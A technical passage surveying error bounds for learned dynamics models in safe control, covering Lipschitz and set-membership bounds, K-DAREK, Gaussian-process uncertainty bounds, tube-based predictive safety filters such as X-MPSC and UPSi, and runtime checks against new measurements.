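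This confidence is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. The safety guarantee uses three such constants and holds with probability ρ³, or 86% for ρ = 95%. Noise also ruins the estimate, because errors of ±0.005 in readings at two points 0.001 apart can by themselves produce a slope of 10. In tests with a quadcopter and a robot arm, a planner that used the same learned model without the error bound could become unsafe.

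### Keeping every model that fits

The Lipschitz bound covers every function that is no steeper than L_f and agrees with the data to within the noise. Control engineers call this approach *set membership*. It becomes far more efficient if they know the formula for the dynamics except for the values of some parameters.

Suppose the next state equals *a* times the current state, plus noise of at most 0.1. In one recording, the state goes from 1 to 0.85, so *a* lies between 0.75 and 0.95. In another, it goes from 2 to 1.5, so *a* lies between 0.70 and 0.80. Only values from 0.75 to 0.80 fit both recordings, and this range bounds the dynamics at every state, including states far from the data. A linear model of a machine with twelve state components and four commands has 192 unknown numbers, and bounding them is a much smaller problem than covering 4 × 10¹⁵ cells.

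Li and colleagues analyse this method for linear systems. As long as the noise stays within its bound, the set contains the true system by construction, even if the noise isn't random. For several common noise distributions, the set's diameter shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of samples. The usual confidence regions around a least-squares fit shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, but they depend less strongly on the number of states and commands.

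A wrong assumption sometimes shows up in the data. If the engineer in the example had set the noise bound to 0.05, the two recordings would have given ranges of 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.725 to 0.775. No value fits both, so either the bound or the linear formula must be wrong. With only the first recording, the engineer would have got 0.80 to 0.90 with no warning, even if the true value were 0.78.

### K-DAREK

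In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2026) design K-DAREK, a network whose structure gives a tighter bound than the plain Lipschitz formula. It passes each input through its own small network and adds the results to form a few features. A *spline*, a curve of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, then turns each feature into part of the output.

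The knots come from training samples, so the error there is measurable. Between knots, a classical formula limits the error of a spline with pieces of degree p:

$$\frac{L^{(p+1)}}{(p+1)!}\,\prod_{i}|x-\tau_i|$$

The product runs over the p + 1 knots τᵢ used for that piece, and L^(p+1) limits how fast the true curve's p-th derivative can change. For the small networks, the bound is a Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest knot. K-DAREK multiplies this by the spline stage's Lipschitz constant and adds the error bound for the splines.

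During training, the method rescales the small networks' weights to keep their Lipschitz constants at a chosen value. When Ataei and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average bound on a test function grew from 10 to 2,379, although the predictions were about as accurate.

The guarantee depends on a Lipschitz constant for f and on treating the true function as a chain of two stages, like the network's, with the constant divided equally between them. Ataei and colleagues estimate the constants numerically from the training data, so their experiments do not test a certified bound.

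#### Misses and widths on a cosine

The first test function is 10 cos(x) for x between −2π and 2π, with 50 training samples and ten repetitions. The ensemble has ten spline networks, and its interval is ±3σ. DAREK is an earlier version of K-DAREK.

| Method | Points missed | Points missed with extra knots |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-member ensemble, ±3σ | 4.3% | 0.36% |
| DAREK | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| K-DAREK | 0.27% | 0% |

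The extra knots lie beyond the ends of the range and improve the fit near its edges. They cut the ensemble's miss rate to a twelfth with the same multiplier and number of members. An engineer therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on one network design holds for another. A valid deterministic bound never misses, so K-DAREK's 0.27% means that at least one assumption failed in some of the runs.

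In another test, each neural network had about 200 parameters and each method was trained on 1,000 samples of cos(x). SNGP and DUE are networks that end in an approximate Gaussian process. The half-width is the average distance from the prediction to the edge of the interval.

| Method | Points missed | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, ±3σ | 36% | 0.02 |
| Approximate Gaussian process, ±3σ | 0% | 0.23 |
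| SNGP, ±3σ | 3.7% | 0.41 |
| Three-member ensemble, ±3σ | 2.8% | 0.89 |
| DUE, ±3σ | 0% | 1.52 |
| K-DAREK | 0% | 2.07 |
| DAREK | 0.1% | 4.09 |

A cosine stays between −1 and 1, so predicting 0 ± 1 everywhere is always correct and requires no data. K-DAREK's bound was more than twice as wide on average. The network's typical error was only about 0.03, so the bound was about 65 times as large as the error. The result on 10 cos(x) was similar, with an average half-width of 10.1 for a function that stays within ±10. The bound is tighter than average near a knot and may be useful there, but on average it gave a robust controller less information than the function's range would have.

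The exact Gaussian process failed in the opposite way. Its typical error was about 0.045, more than twice the half-width of its intervals.

#### A constant that is too small

Ataei and colleagues also tested what happens when the Lipschitz constant is too low, again on 10 cos(x) but with noise added.

| Share of the full constant | Points missed | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 |
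| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 |

They attribute the 1.5% in the first row to the noise. The prediction error was about the same in all three cases, so an engineer couldn't have used it to detect the wrong constant.

In a further test, they added a bump of height 10 in the middle of five simple curves and removed all training samples around it. K-DAREK missed no points in the gap, with average half-widths from 7 to 37, while SNGP and DUE missed more than half. The result is only partly reassuring, because the bump is wide enough to reach the training data. On the flat curve, its slope is 2.4 at the edge of the gap and at most 3.0 inside, so the training data already include most of the steepness. With a narrower bump, such as 10 exp(−2x²), the data would look flat and the estimated constant would be close to zero.

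#### Real data and a driving task

On six real datasets, including ones on concrete strength and house prices, the ±3σ intervals of five-member ensembles missed 28% to 45% of the values when the networks used two inputs, and 4% to 21% when they used all of them. The bounds from K-DAREK's two-layer version missed 0.75% of the values on one dataset and none on the others. These figures count noisy observations, which the spread of an ensemble's predictions isn't meant to cover. Ataei and colleagues note that a sufficiently wide bound never misses, and they give no widths for these datasets.

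On a task of locating faces in photographs, they also measured how often uncertainty increases with distance from the data. It did so at 22% to 59% of the test points for the ensembles, which is no better than chance, and at 69% to 98% for K-DAREK. Some faces still fell outside K-DAREK's bounds, which they blame partly on Lipschitz constants that were too low.

The last test used the bounds in a control barrier function for a simulated car that had to reach its goal among other cars. The reported averages correspond to about 10 collisions in 1,350 runs with K-DAREK and 18 with DAREK, a difference that could be due to chance. Ataei and colleagues didn't include an ensemble in this comparison.

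### Gaussian processes, where kσ is a proved bound

For one kind of model, a multiple of the standard deviation really is a uniform bound. A Gaussian process compares points with a *kernel* κ(z, z′), a measure of similarity that is often 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. Let 𝐊 be the matrix of similarities between the samples, κ(z) the vector of their similarities to z, and λ the noise variance assumed by the model. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured values 𝐲:

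$$\mu(z)=h(z)^{\top}\mathbf y,\qquad h(z)=(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}\kappa(z),\qquad \sigma^2(z)=\kappa(z,z)-\kappa(z)^{\top}h(z)$$

The proof assumes that f belongs to the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) and that its norm there, ‖f‖, is at most a known number B. This space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps κ(·, c) and limits of such sums. The norm measures how large and rough a function is. The common squared-exponential kernel has a bell-shaped bump whose width is the *length scale*. With this kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25, and one that does so over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 20.

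Without noise in the measurements, the error is f(z) minus a weighted sum of the values f(zᵢ). In the function space this is an inner product, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big|f(z)-\sum_i h_i(z)f(z_i)\Big|\ \le\ \|f\|\,\sqrt{\sigma^2(z)-\lambda\|h(z)\|^2}\ \le\ B\,\sigma(z)$$

The square root is the largest error that any function of norm 1 could have at z, given the sample locations. σ can support a guarantee here because it comes from a worst case over all functions in the space, and the argument holds at every z at once.

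Noise in the measurements adds a second term to the multiplier. For λ up to 1, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula equivalent to

$$k=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf K\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, f then lies within kσ of the mean at all points and for all sample sizes. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The guarantee still holds when earlier measurements influence where the next sample is taken, as happens under feedback. For n state components, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* replaces δ with δ/n.

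The determinant grows as data arrive, so the multiplier k has to grow too. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, criticise the common practice in control of keeping k constant, because it voids the guarantees.

They tested their bound on 50 random functions with norm 2, drawing 10,000 datasets of 50 samples for each. The multipliers for the squared-exponential kernel ranged from 4.20 for δ = 0.1 to 4.88 for δ = 0.0001, and every function lay inside its bounds for every dataset. These multipliers aren't safe to reuse, because the 2021 formula leaves out the division by √λ, which makes k too small whenever λ is below 1. With λ set to the actual noise variance of 0.25, the later formula would give more than 6.3 for δ = 0.1 and more than 7.7 for δ = 0.0001.

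#### Noise that isn't Gaussian

Teutsch and colleagues bound the effects of the unknown function and the noise separately. The bound on the function's effect is B times the square root above. The bound on the noise's effect depends on what the engineer knows about the noise, which may be correlated over time.

The bound can be extended to every state by laying a grid over the region, applying the union bound to the grid points and adding a small term for the gaps between them. The engineer doesn't have to collect data at these points. For noise with Gaussian-like tails, the noise factor depends on the number of grid points only through its logarithm. With a region of length 10 per axis, grid points within 0.01 of every state and δ = 0.001, the factor is 5.4 for one input and 7.6 for three. If the engineer knows only the noise variance, the factor is about 1,000 for one input and 1.1 million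 for three, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Teutsch and colleagues tested their bound on a controller that must satisfy a safety constraint despite an unknown term in the dynamics. With many samples, the controller could find a command guaranteed to satisfy the constraint at more states using their bound than using two earlier ones.

The test also shows that B is easy to set too low. Teutsch and colleagues used B = 1, but the unknown term exp(−x²) sin(10x) reaches 0.98 and −0.98 at two points more than four length scales apart. Those two values alone require a norm of at least 1.38, so the theorem doesn't cover their example.

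#### When the norm or the kernel is wrong

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that a wrong value led to significant safety violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes an algorithm whose safety relies only on a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. That is true for estimates from data, but a Lipschitz constant has a physical meaning that the norm lacks, and an engineer can often derive it from lengths, masses and the strongest forces, as for the pendulum.

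A wrong kernel can also invalidate the bound. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe drew functions with a length scale of 0.2 and gave the model a length scale of 0.5, so the true functions were rougher than the model assumed. The bound failed more often than allowed on 2 of 50 functions for δ = 0.1 and on 13 of 50 for δ = 0.0001.

Choosing too short a length scale is safer, because the kernel's space still contains the true function. The 2021 paper concludes that the bound holds unchanged, but the function's norm can be larger in the new space. For example, a kernel bump with length scale 0.5 has norm 1 in its own space and 1.36 in the space for length scale 0.2 (taken over the whole real line), so the engineer may have to raise B as well.

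Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also prove a bound that allows for a limited difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. It contained every function in their test, but its average width was about 95, a result they describe as showing "some conservatism". With this kernel, a function of norm 2 always stays between −2 and 2, so the bound gave no information beyond the norm.

### Why the proof doesn't cover ensembles

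A Gaussian process's σ depends only on the kernel, λ and the positions of the samples, and with a squared-exponential kernel it always increases far from the data. An ensemble's σ depends on the measured values, the starting weights and the training run, and it can be zero far from any sample. No inequality relates an ensemble's σ to the worst error over a class of functions, so multiplying it by B does not give a guaranteed error bound. If an ensemble replaces the Gaussian process in a theorem, the proof therefore no longer applies, and the calibrated-model assumption has to be made without it.

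An engineer can still use the theorem with an ensemble by fitting a Gaussian process to the errors of the ensemble's mean μ on held-out samples. The bound then covers f − μ if the engineer knows its norm in the kernel's function space. With a squared-exponential kernel, f − μ generally lies outside that space, because the space contains only very smooth functions and a ReLU network has kinks. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, but no continuous kernel allows jumps like those from dry friction.

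### Verifying a network is a different task

Software such as CROWN and auto_LiRPA also produces bounds that hold at every point of a region, but they are bounds on the network's output, not on its error. The software follows a range of inputs through the layers of a trained network, using only the network's weights, to find limits on the output. For the pendulum, it might prove that the mean prediction stays between 12.9 and 13.1 rad/s² for all angles within 0.01 rad of 1.8 rad. The proof would be correct even though the true acceleration there is 14.3 rad/s², because it covers only the network's predictions.

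Ataei and colleagues applied a CROWN-based method to the same network as K-DAREK's bound. They stress that CROWN bounds how much the network's output can vary, whereas K-DAREK bounds the output's distance from the unknown function.

Verification is still useful for the network's part of the problem, because it can supply L_μ for a small region instead of the whole state space. Between 1.7 and 1.8 rad, the slope of the true acceleration never exceeds 3.4. If verification shows that the slope of the mean prediction stays below 10 there, the bound at 1.8 rad drops from 3.77 to 2.14. Verification can also find a lower limit on σ over a whole cell, so the engineer can check kσ against η throughout the cell instead of at a few test points. However, verification only works up to a certain network size, and Knuth and colleagues found that a method for tightly bounding a network's Lipschitz constant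 couldn't handle the networks they used. L_f and w̄ still have to come from knowledge of the machine.

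## Using the bound while the system runs

A bound η(z) limits the error of a single prediction. The game of Wang and colleagues uses only this bound, but its grid becomes too large beyond a few state components. *Predictive safety filters* avoid the grid by planning only from the machine's current state. At each step, another controller, often one that is still learning, proposes a command. The filter then searches for an N-step plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed command, satisfies all constraints and ends in a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the machine safe. It applies the plan's first command and plans again. Checking the constraints requires a bound on how far the machine can stray from the plan over N steps.

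### From one step to a tube

Suppose a machine has a single state x, and its next state is 1.2x + u + e, where the model error e is at most 0.1 in either direction. The filter plans a path z with commands v as if e were zero. If the real state is within r of the plan now, it is within 1.2r + 0.1 of it one step later. With a for the factor 1.2 and η for the one-step bound, the half-width grows as

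$$r_{n+1}=|a|\,r_n+\eta,\qquad r_0=0$$

The intervals from zₙ − rₙ to zₙ + rₙ form a *tube* around the plan. After ten steps its half-width is 2.60, or 26 times the one-step error.

Feedback keeps the tube narrow. If the machine applies u = v + K(x − z) with K = −0.7, each deviation shrinks by half before the next error is added, since 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The half-width then never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, however long the plan is. The corrections can reach 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so if the machine accepts commands up to ±1, the filter may plan only with commands up to ±0.86. If the model's gain is uncertain, η must cover the corrected command as well as the planned one.

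With several state components, filters usually describe the tube by ellipsoids. The sum of two ellipsoids generally isn't an ellipsoid, so the filter encloses it in a slightly larger one. For shape matrices S₁ and S₂, a common choice is

$$S=(1+\alpha^{-1})\,S_1+(1+\alpha)\,S_2,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}S_1/\operatorname{tr}S_2}$$

With one component, this adds the two half-widths. Variances of independent noise combine by adding the matrices themselves, S₁ + S₂, which gives a much narrower tube. In the example with feedback, its half-width would level off at 0.115. But a model error can push in the same direction at every step, and a constant error of 0.1 moves the machine to 0.2, outside that tube.

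### What linearisation leaves out

Ellipsoids stay ellipsoids only under linear maps, so the filter replaces the learned dynamics near the plan with a linear approximation. Suppose the true next state is 1.2x + x²/2 + u + e and the plan stays at zero. The linear approximation drops the x²/2 term, which can add as much as r²/2 to the deviation at each step when |x| ≤ r.

| Step | Linear, no feedback | Linear, feedback | Curved, no feedback | Curved, feedback |
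|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.20 | over 10,000 | 0.26 |

A linearised tube ignores curvature, so it would give the values in the linear columns for the curved machine too. With feedback, this mistake looks harmless here because the curved tube still levels off, at 0.28. But if the one-step error were 0.13 instead of 0.10, the linearised tube would level off at 0.26, while the real deviation could grow without limit. Once the one-step error exceeds 0.125, feedback can't remove as much deviation as the error and the curvature together add.

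The filter can allow for the dropped term if it knows how quickly the slope of the dynamics changes. For constant noise and a single component, the allowance in UPSi's proof is

$$e^{\max}=\frac{\ell}{2}\,\big(r+|K|\,r\big)^2$$

where ℓ is a Lipschitz constant for the slope. In the example ℓ is 1, so the allowance is 1.45r², almost three times the r²/2 that is needed, because the formula doesn't use the fact that the command acts linearly. With this allowance, even the tube with feedback keeps growing and reaches 7.2 after ten steps. A filter with so wide a tube would reject almost every plan, which makes it tempting to leave the allowance out.

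### How planning finds the model's mistakes

A planner compares many candidate plans and picks the one the model predicts will do best. Each prediction is the true result plus an error, so the planner tends to pick plans whose errors make them look better than they are. If 100 plans are equally good and their prediction errors are independent and Gaussian, the prediction for the chosen plan is too optimistic by 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10,000 plans, the average rises to about 3.9.

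Safety filters have the same problem, since they need only one plan that looks safe. Suppose the machine is in a state from which none of 100 candidate plans is safe, and the model misclassifies each as safe with probability 1%. If these errors are independent, the filter has about a 63% chance of finding at least one unsafe plan that looks safe. A better optimiser searches more plans, so it is more likely to find such an error.

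Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, repeats this selection thousands of times. Each update moves the controller towards states where the model predicts high reward, even if the prediction is wrong. Once the machine visits such a state, the new data correct the model, but the machine may already have crashed. A uniform bound protects against this because it holds at every state in its region, whereas coverage measured on earlier data allows exceptions, and the search steers the controller towards them.

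Requiring several ensemble members to predict that a plan is safe makes model errors harder to exploit. If five members each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting that an unsafe plan is safe, all five would do so once in ten billion cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 1%.

### X-MPSC: every member must approve

X-MPSC, Gronauer and colleagues' filter with one tube per ensemble member, follows this principle. It searches for a single sequence of commands under which all five tubes satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set. If it finds none, it continues with the rest of the previous plan, which leads back to the terminal set.

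This gives an argument for permanent safety. The machine starts where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. At every later step, either the filter finds a new plan or the old one still works. The argument requires the real trajectory to stay inside the members' tubes or at least between them. Lying between them is enough because the constraint set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points. It would not be enough for a robot steering around a pillar, because the tubes could pass on both sides and leave the pillar between them.

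Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model "very strong". The width of the tubes does little to make it more plausible, because the formulas add an ellipsoid of only one predicted standard deviation at each step. If the Gaussian noise is estimated correctly, that ellipsoid contains 39% of the noise in the first step for a pendulum with two state components, but only about 0.001% for a drone with twelve. The tubes are more conservative in later steps, because the filter adds the ellipsoids' sizes rather than their variances.

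The implementation also departs from the argument in two ways. Feedback narrows a tube only if it stabilises the machine, but Gronauer and colleagues set every entry of the feedback matrix K to 0.5 in all tasks. They expect that tuning it would reduce violations. They also estimate the terminal set as the convex hull of earlier states where the filter found a plan, so a state that the model wrongly classified as safe can become part of the target set for later plans. Using an older version of the set delays this but doesn't rule it out.

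The tests of X-MPSC used a simulated pendulum, cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole), two-joint arm and drone. The initial data were 8,000 samples from the backup controller, less than three minutes of operation at 50 Hz. In most tasks the filter failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case for the arm it failed in about 39%. Across 54 configurations on the pendulum, larger ensembles led to fewer violations, but they are also more restrictive because a single outlying member can block a safe plan.

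Including a hand-written model whose parameters were off by 20% reduced violations by about a factor of ten. This is consistent with the ensemble members sharing errors that don't show up in their disagreement, since the hand-written part improves all their predictions at once.

### UPSi: planning where the members agree

UPSi, the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, uses disagreement differently. It merges the members into one prediction, giving more weight to those that predict less noise, and restricts plans to a *certain set* where the members disagree little compared with the noise. For one component with combined noise standard deviation s and ensemble standard deviation σ, the condition is

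$$G=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\ \ge\ \xi,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sigma\le s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\xi}{\xi}}$$

With a threshold ξ of 0.9, σ may be at most a third of s. Inside the certain set, UPSi makes no further use of σ. It sets the tube's width from the noise and the linearisation allowance only, so it has no multiplier k and treats the model error as zero.

The proofs rest on five assumptions:

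- A known controller keeps the machine safe around its starting states, and its data make the model certain there.
- Inside the certain set, no member underestimates the noise variance.
- Inside the certain set, the model's expected next state equals the real one.
- With more data, the noise estimates improve and the certain set never shrinks.
- The dynamics are smooth, with known Lipschitz constants for their slope, the noise level and G.

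The main theorem uses the second, third and fifth. Let ℛₙ be the set of all states the machine can reach in n steps under bounded noise, and 𝒫ₙ the tube at step n. Then

$$\mathcal R_n\subseteq\mathcal P_n\quad\text{for every step }n\text{ of the plan}$$

This shows that the tube is wide enough, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will always find a plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that it will, and that the system therefore stays safe permanently, under two more assumptions about the terminal set and how tubes from successive steps fit together.

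#### Whether agreement rules out bias

The third assumption is that the members share no bias where their disagreement is small. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that, with enough model capacity, a lack of disagreement indicates accurate predictions, and they cite earlier experiments that support this. The assumption is plausible where data are dense. It also helps that the members learn their noise outputs, because a member that is consistently wrong on its training data can improve its fit by predicting more noise there, which widens the tube.

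Away from the data, the predicted noise doesn't have to grow with the bias. Suppose every ensemble member predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.5 rad/s² for the pendulum from the first example, and G is computed for the acceleration alone. At 0.5 rad, where the mean prediction is off by 0.05 rad/s², G is 0.25/0.286 = 0.87, so UPSi with ξ = 0.9 would not plan there. At 1.8 rad, where the mean prediction is off by 1.33 rad/s², G is 0.25/0.27 = 0.93, so UPSi would plan there and add nothing for model error.

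UPSi compares the average of G over the state components with the threshold ξ, which weakens the condition further. A drone has twelve state components. If the ensemble members agree perfectly on eleven and disagree completely on the twelfth, the average is 11/12 ≈ 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Requiring G ≥ ξ in each component would prevent this.

Low disagreement therefore isn't enough to justify the assumption, but an engineer can test it with held-out runs inside the certain set. The average error at similar states estimates the bias there, and with 400 independent samples the estimate is accurate to about a tenth of the noise standard deviation. The engineer can then widen the tube by a bound on the remaining error. Even if the true value behaved like a sixth Gaussian member, the typical error at the edge of the certain set would still be about 0.4s.

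#### Tests with and without the guarantee

The 100,000 simulated cart-pole runs mentioned earlier tested this theorem, and all of them stayed inside the predicted sets. Frauenknecht and colleagues took the Lipschitz constants and the noise bound as known, and trained five ensemble members on 30,000 simulated runs to get a highly accurate model. All the test runs started from one state and used feedback around a plan of zero commands. A tube without the linearisation allowance still contained the vast majority of them.

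If the runs are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.003% of runs from that state leave the tube. It supports the formulas for propagating noise over several steps. It provides little evidence about bias, because the model had ample data and the researchers assumed that the plan lay in the certain set.

They then used UPSi while a controller learned three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds per task. They set all Lipschitz constants to zero, removed the feedback, and required only the planned path, not the whole tube, to stay in the certain set. They state that these simplifications break the formal guarantee. The tube in these experiments also adds variances instead of half-widths, like the narrower tube in the scalar example.

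| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State components | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Threshold ξ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of the predicted Gaussian inside the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Training steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Commands changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Commands changed in evaluation, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
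| Time to compute a plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi violated the constraints less often than X-MPSC in all three tasks, with similar rewards. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the violations over training but give no totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The rows on missing plans don't measure it, because having a plan doesn't determine whether a step violates the constraints.

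The improvement was larger for the cart-pole and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is because X-MPSC has no protection against exploiting the model, which matters more when the state has many components. That may be right, but UPSi also intervened far more often, changing at least 81% of the drone's commands, and could be safer simply because it is more restrictive. Running UPSi without the certainty condition would distinguish between the two explanations.

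The drone's tube contained only 40% of the model's predicted distribution, so covering nearly all possible outcomes can't explain its success. The filter takes at least ten seconds to compute each plan, which is hundreds of times too slow for a drone that needs a new command every 0.02 seconds. When the stored plan runs out before the filter finds a new one, the implementation passes on the learning controller's command unchecked.

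### Checking the box against new measurements

Each step of operation also produces a new measurement, which the controller can compare with the box. If the box is supposed to be a uniform bound, a single error outside it, beyond what noise can explain, disproves that claim, and the controller should switch to a safe fallback at once. One miss in 20 is normal if the claim is 95% marginal coverage, so a single miss does not disprove it.

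Fisac and colleagues designed a check that can react before any measurement falls outside the box. Recomputing their Gaussian-process box and the safe set takes seconds or minutes. Between these updates, they add each new measurement to the Gaussian process, which gives a new mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ for every component j of the model error at the current state x. The probability that the error lies in the old box, with the interval from lⱼ to hⱼ for component j, is then

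$$\lambda(x)=\prod_j\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{h_j-m_j}{s_j}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{l_j-m_j}{s_j}\Big)\Big]$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If λ falls below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over until confidence returns.

Suppose the pendulum's box at 0.5 rad, ±0.57 rad/s² around the mean prediction, came from a Gaussian process. The probability λ that the box contains the error is initially 99.7%. If new measurements nearby suggest an error of 0.50 rad/s² with a standard deviation of 0.10 rad/s², λ drops to 76%. With a threshold of 90%, the safe controller takes over even though the estimated error is still inside the box.

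The result guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the safe controller keeps the safety value V from falling at the current moment. Fisac and colleagues also define a global check of whether the box is correct on an entire surface of constant V around the machine. This would limit the risk for all future time, but it requires the joint probability for many points on the surface, and numerical methods can handle only about 25 at once. They call the local check a useful heuristic.

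The check is also slow to detect that the Gaussian process itself is wrong. Between full updates, the standard deviation sⱼ depends only on where the machine has taken measurements, not on the measured values. A series of measurements far from the predictions therefore shifts the mean but doesn't increase sⱼ.

Fisac and colleagues tested the check on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down close to the ground. They switched on a fan, which pushed the quadrotor in a way not represented in the model's data. With the check, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed region and stayed safe. Without it, the same scenario could end in a collision with the ground, even though a robust safety controller was running. This is good evidence that such a check can help when a disturbance builds up along the machine's path and the machine can turn back. The test covered only one kind of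 disturbance and did not estimate how often the check succeeds.

### Switching on disagreement

The controller can compute how much the ensemble's members disagree about a command before applying it, but it can measure the error only afterwards. It can therefore use disagreement as a warning about places the machine has not yet reached.

The simplest rule is to switch to a backup controller once disagreement exceeds a threshold, but this can be too late for a moving machine. Suppose the pendulum's data end at 0.6 rad, disagreement rises sharply there, and the motor can deliver 4 N·m. If the pendulum passes 0.6 rad faster than about 1.1 rad/s, full torque can no longer stop it from falling, so the controller has to start braking earlier, while the ensemble members still agree.

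One solution is to treat high disagreement as a failure, just as leaving the region where the bound applies is treated as one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) do this for robots that work from camera images in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They point out that a safety filter built on a learned model can confidently classify a risky, unfamiliar situation as safe. They therefore turn the model's uncertainty into a constraint and use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute commands that keep the robot away from both unfamiliar situations and known failures.

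*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains a filter on the same principle. In simulated runs of the learned model, the filter gets the same penalty for entering a region of high uncertainty as for entering a failure state. On a cart-pole and a walking robot with 17 state components, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with three other learning methods. The cart-pole failed at most once per random seed. The paper states that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region treated as certain.

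An engineer also needs evidence for the threshold, and can choose it from held-out runs as the highest disagreement below which the errors stayed within the bound. This works only if disagreement ranks errors correctly, and in Vakalis's experiments it ranked them poorly for unfamiliar commands. Huriot and colleagues instead adapt their threshold during operation, but their guarantee covers only the long-run error rate.

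A backup controller's safety also has to be independent of the learned model. X-MPSC and UPSi both start from a simple controller that keeps the machine safe in a small region. But if the machine is outside that region, it can return only by following a plan computed with the learned model, whose accuracy is now in doubt.

### What a check can catch in time

A check on measured errors is useful if the machine can still recover once the error is visible. In the first example, the controller applies 4.47 N·m to hold the pendulum at 1.8 rad, but holding it there takes 4.78 N·m. Suppose the sensors take 0.1 seconds to measure the acceleration to within 0.1 rad/s². The measurement then differs from the mean prediction by about 1.3 rad/s², far more than the 0.42 that the box allows. By that point, the pendulum has moved only 0.005 rad. A motor that can deliver 5 N·m stops the fall within another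 0.01 rad at full torque, but if the limit is 4.5 N·m, the pendulum falls even though the check detected the error.

Checks therefore work best for slow changes, such as a draining battery or a warming motor, and for disturbances that grow as the machine approaches their source. They work less well for abrupt changes, such as a wheel rolling onto ice or a gripper dropping its load, because the first sign is the error itself. The machine then needs enough room to stay safe until the fallback takes effect, so the box has to cover such events in advance.

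Measurements can reveal an error that all ensemble members share, which disagreement between the members can't, but only once the machine reaches the states where the error occurs. Neither check can reveal a faulty position sensor that shifts predictions and measurements by the same amount.

Measured errors also cover only the commands that the machine applies. In ordinary operation these are mostly gentle, while a backup controller often uses full power. A check could therefore show good agreement for hours and still miss the error that matters in an emergency. To find it, an engineer has to try short bursts of the backup controller's commands in states where a mistake does no harm.
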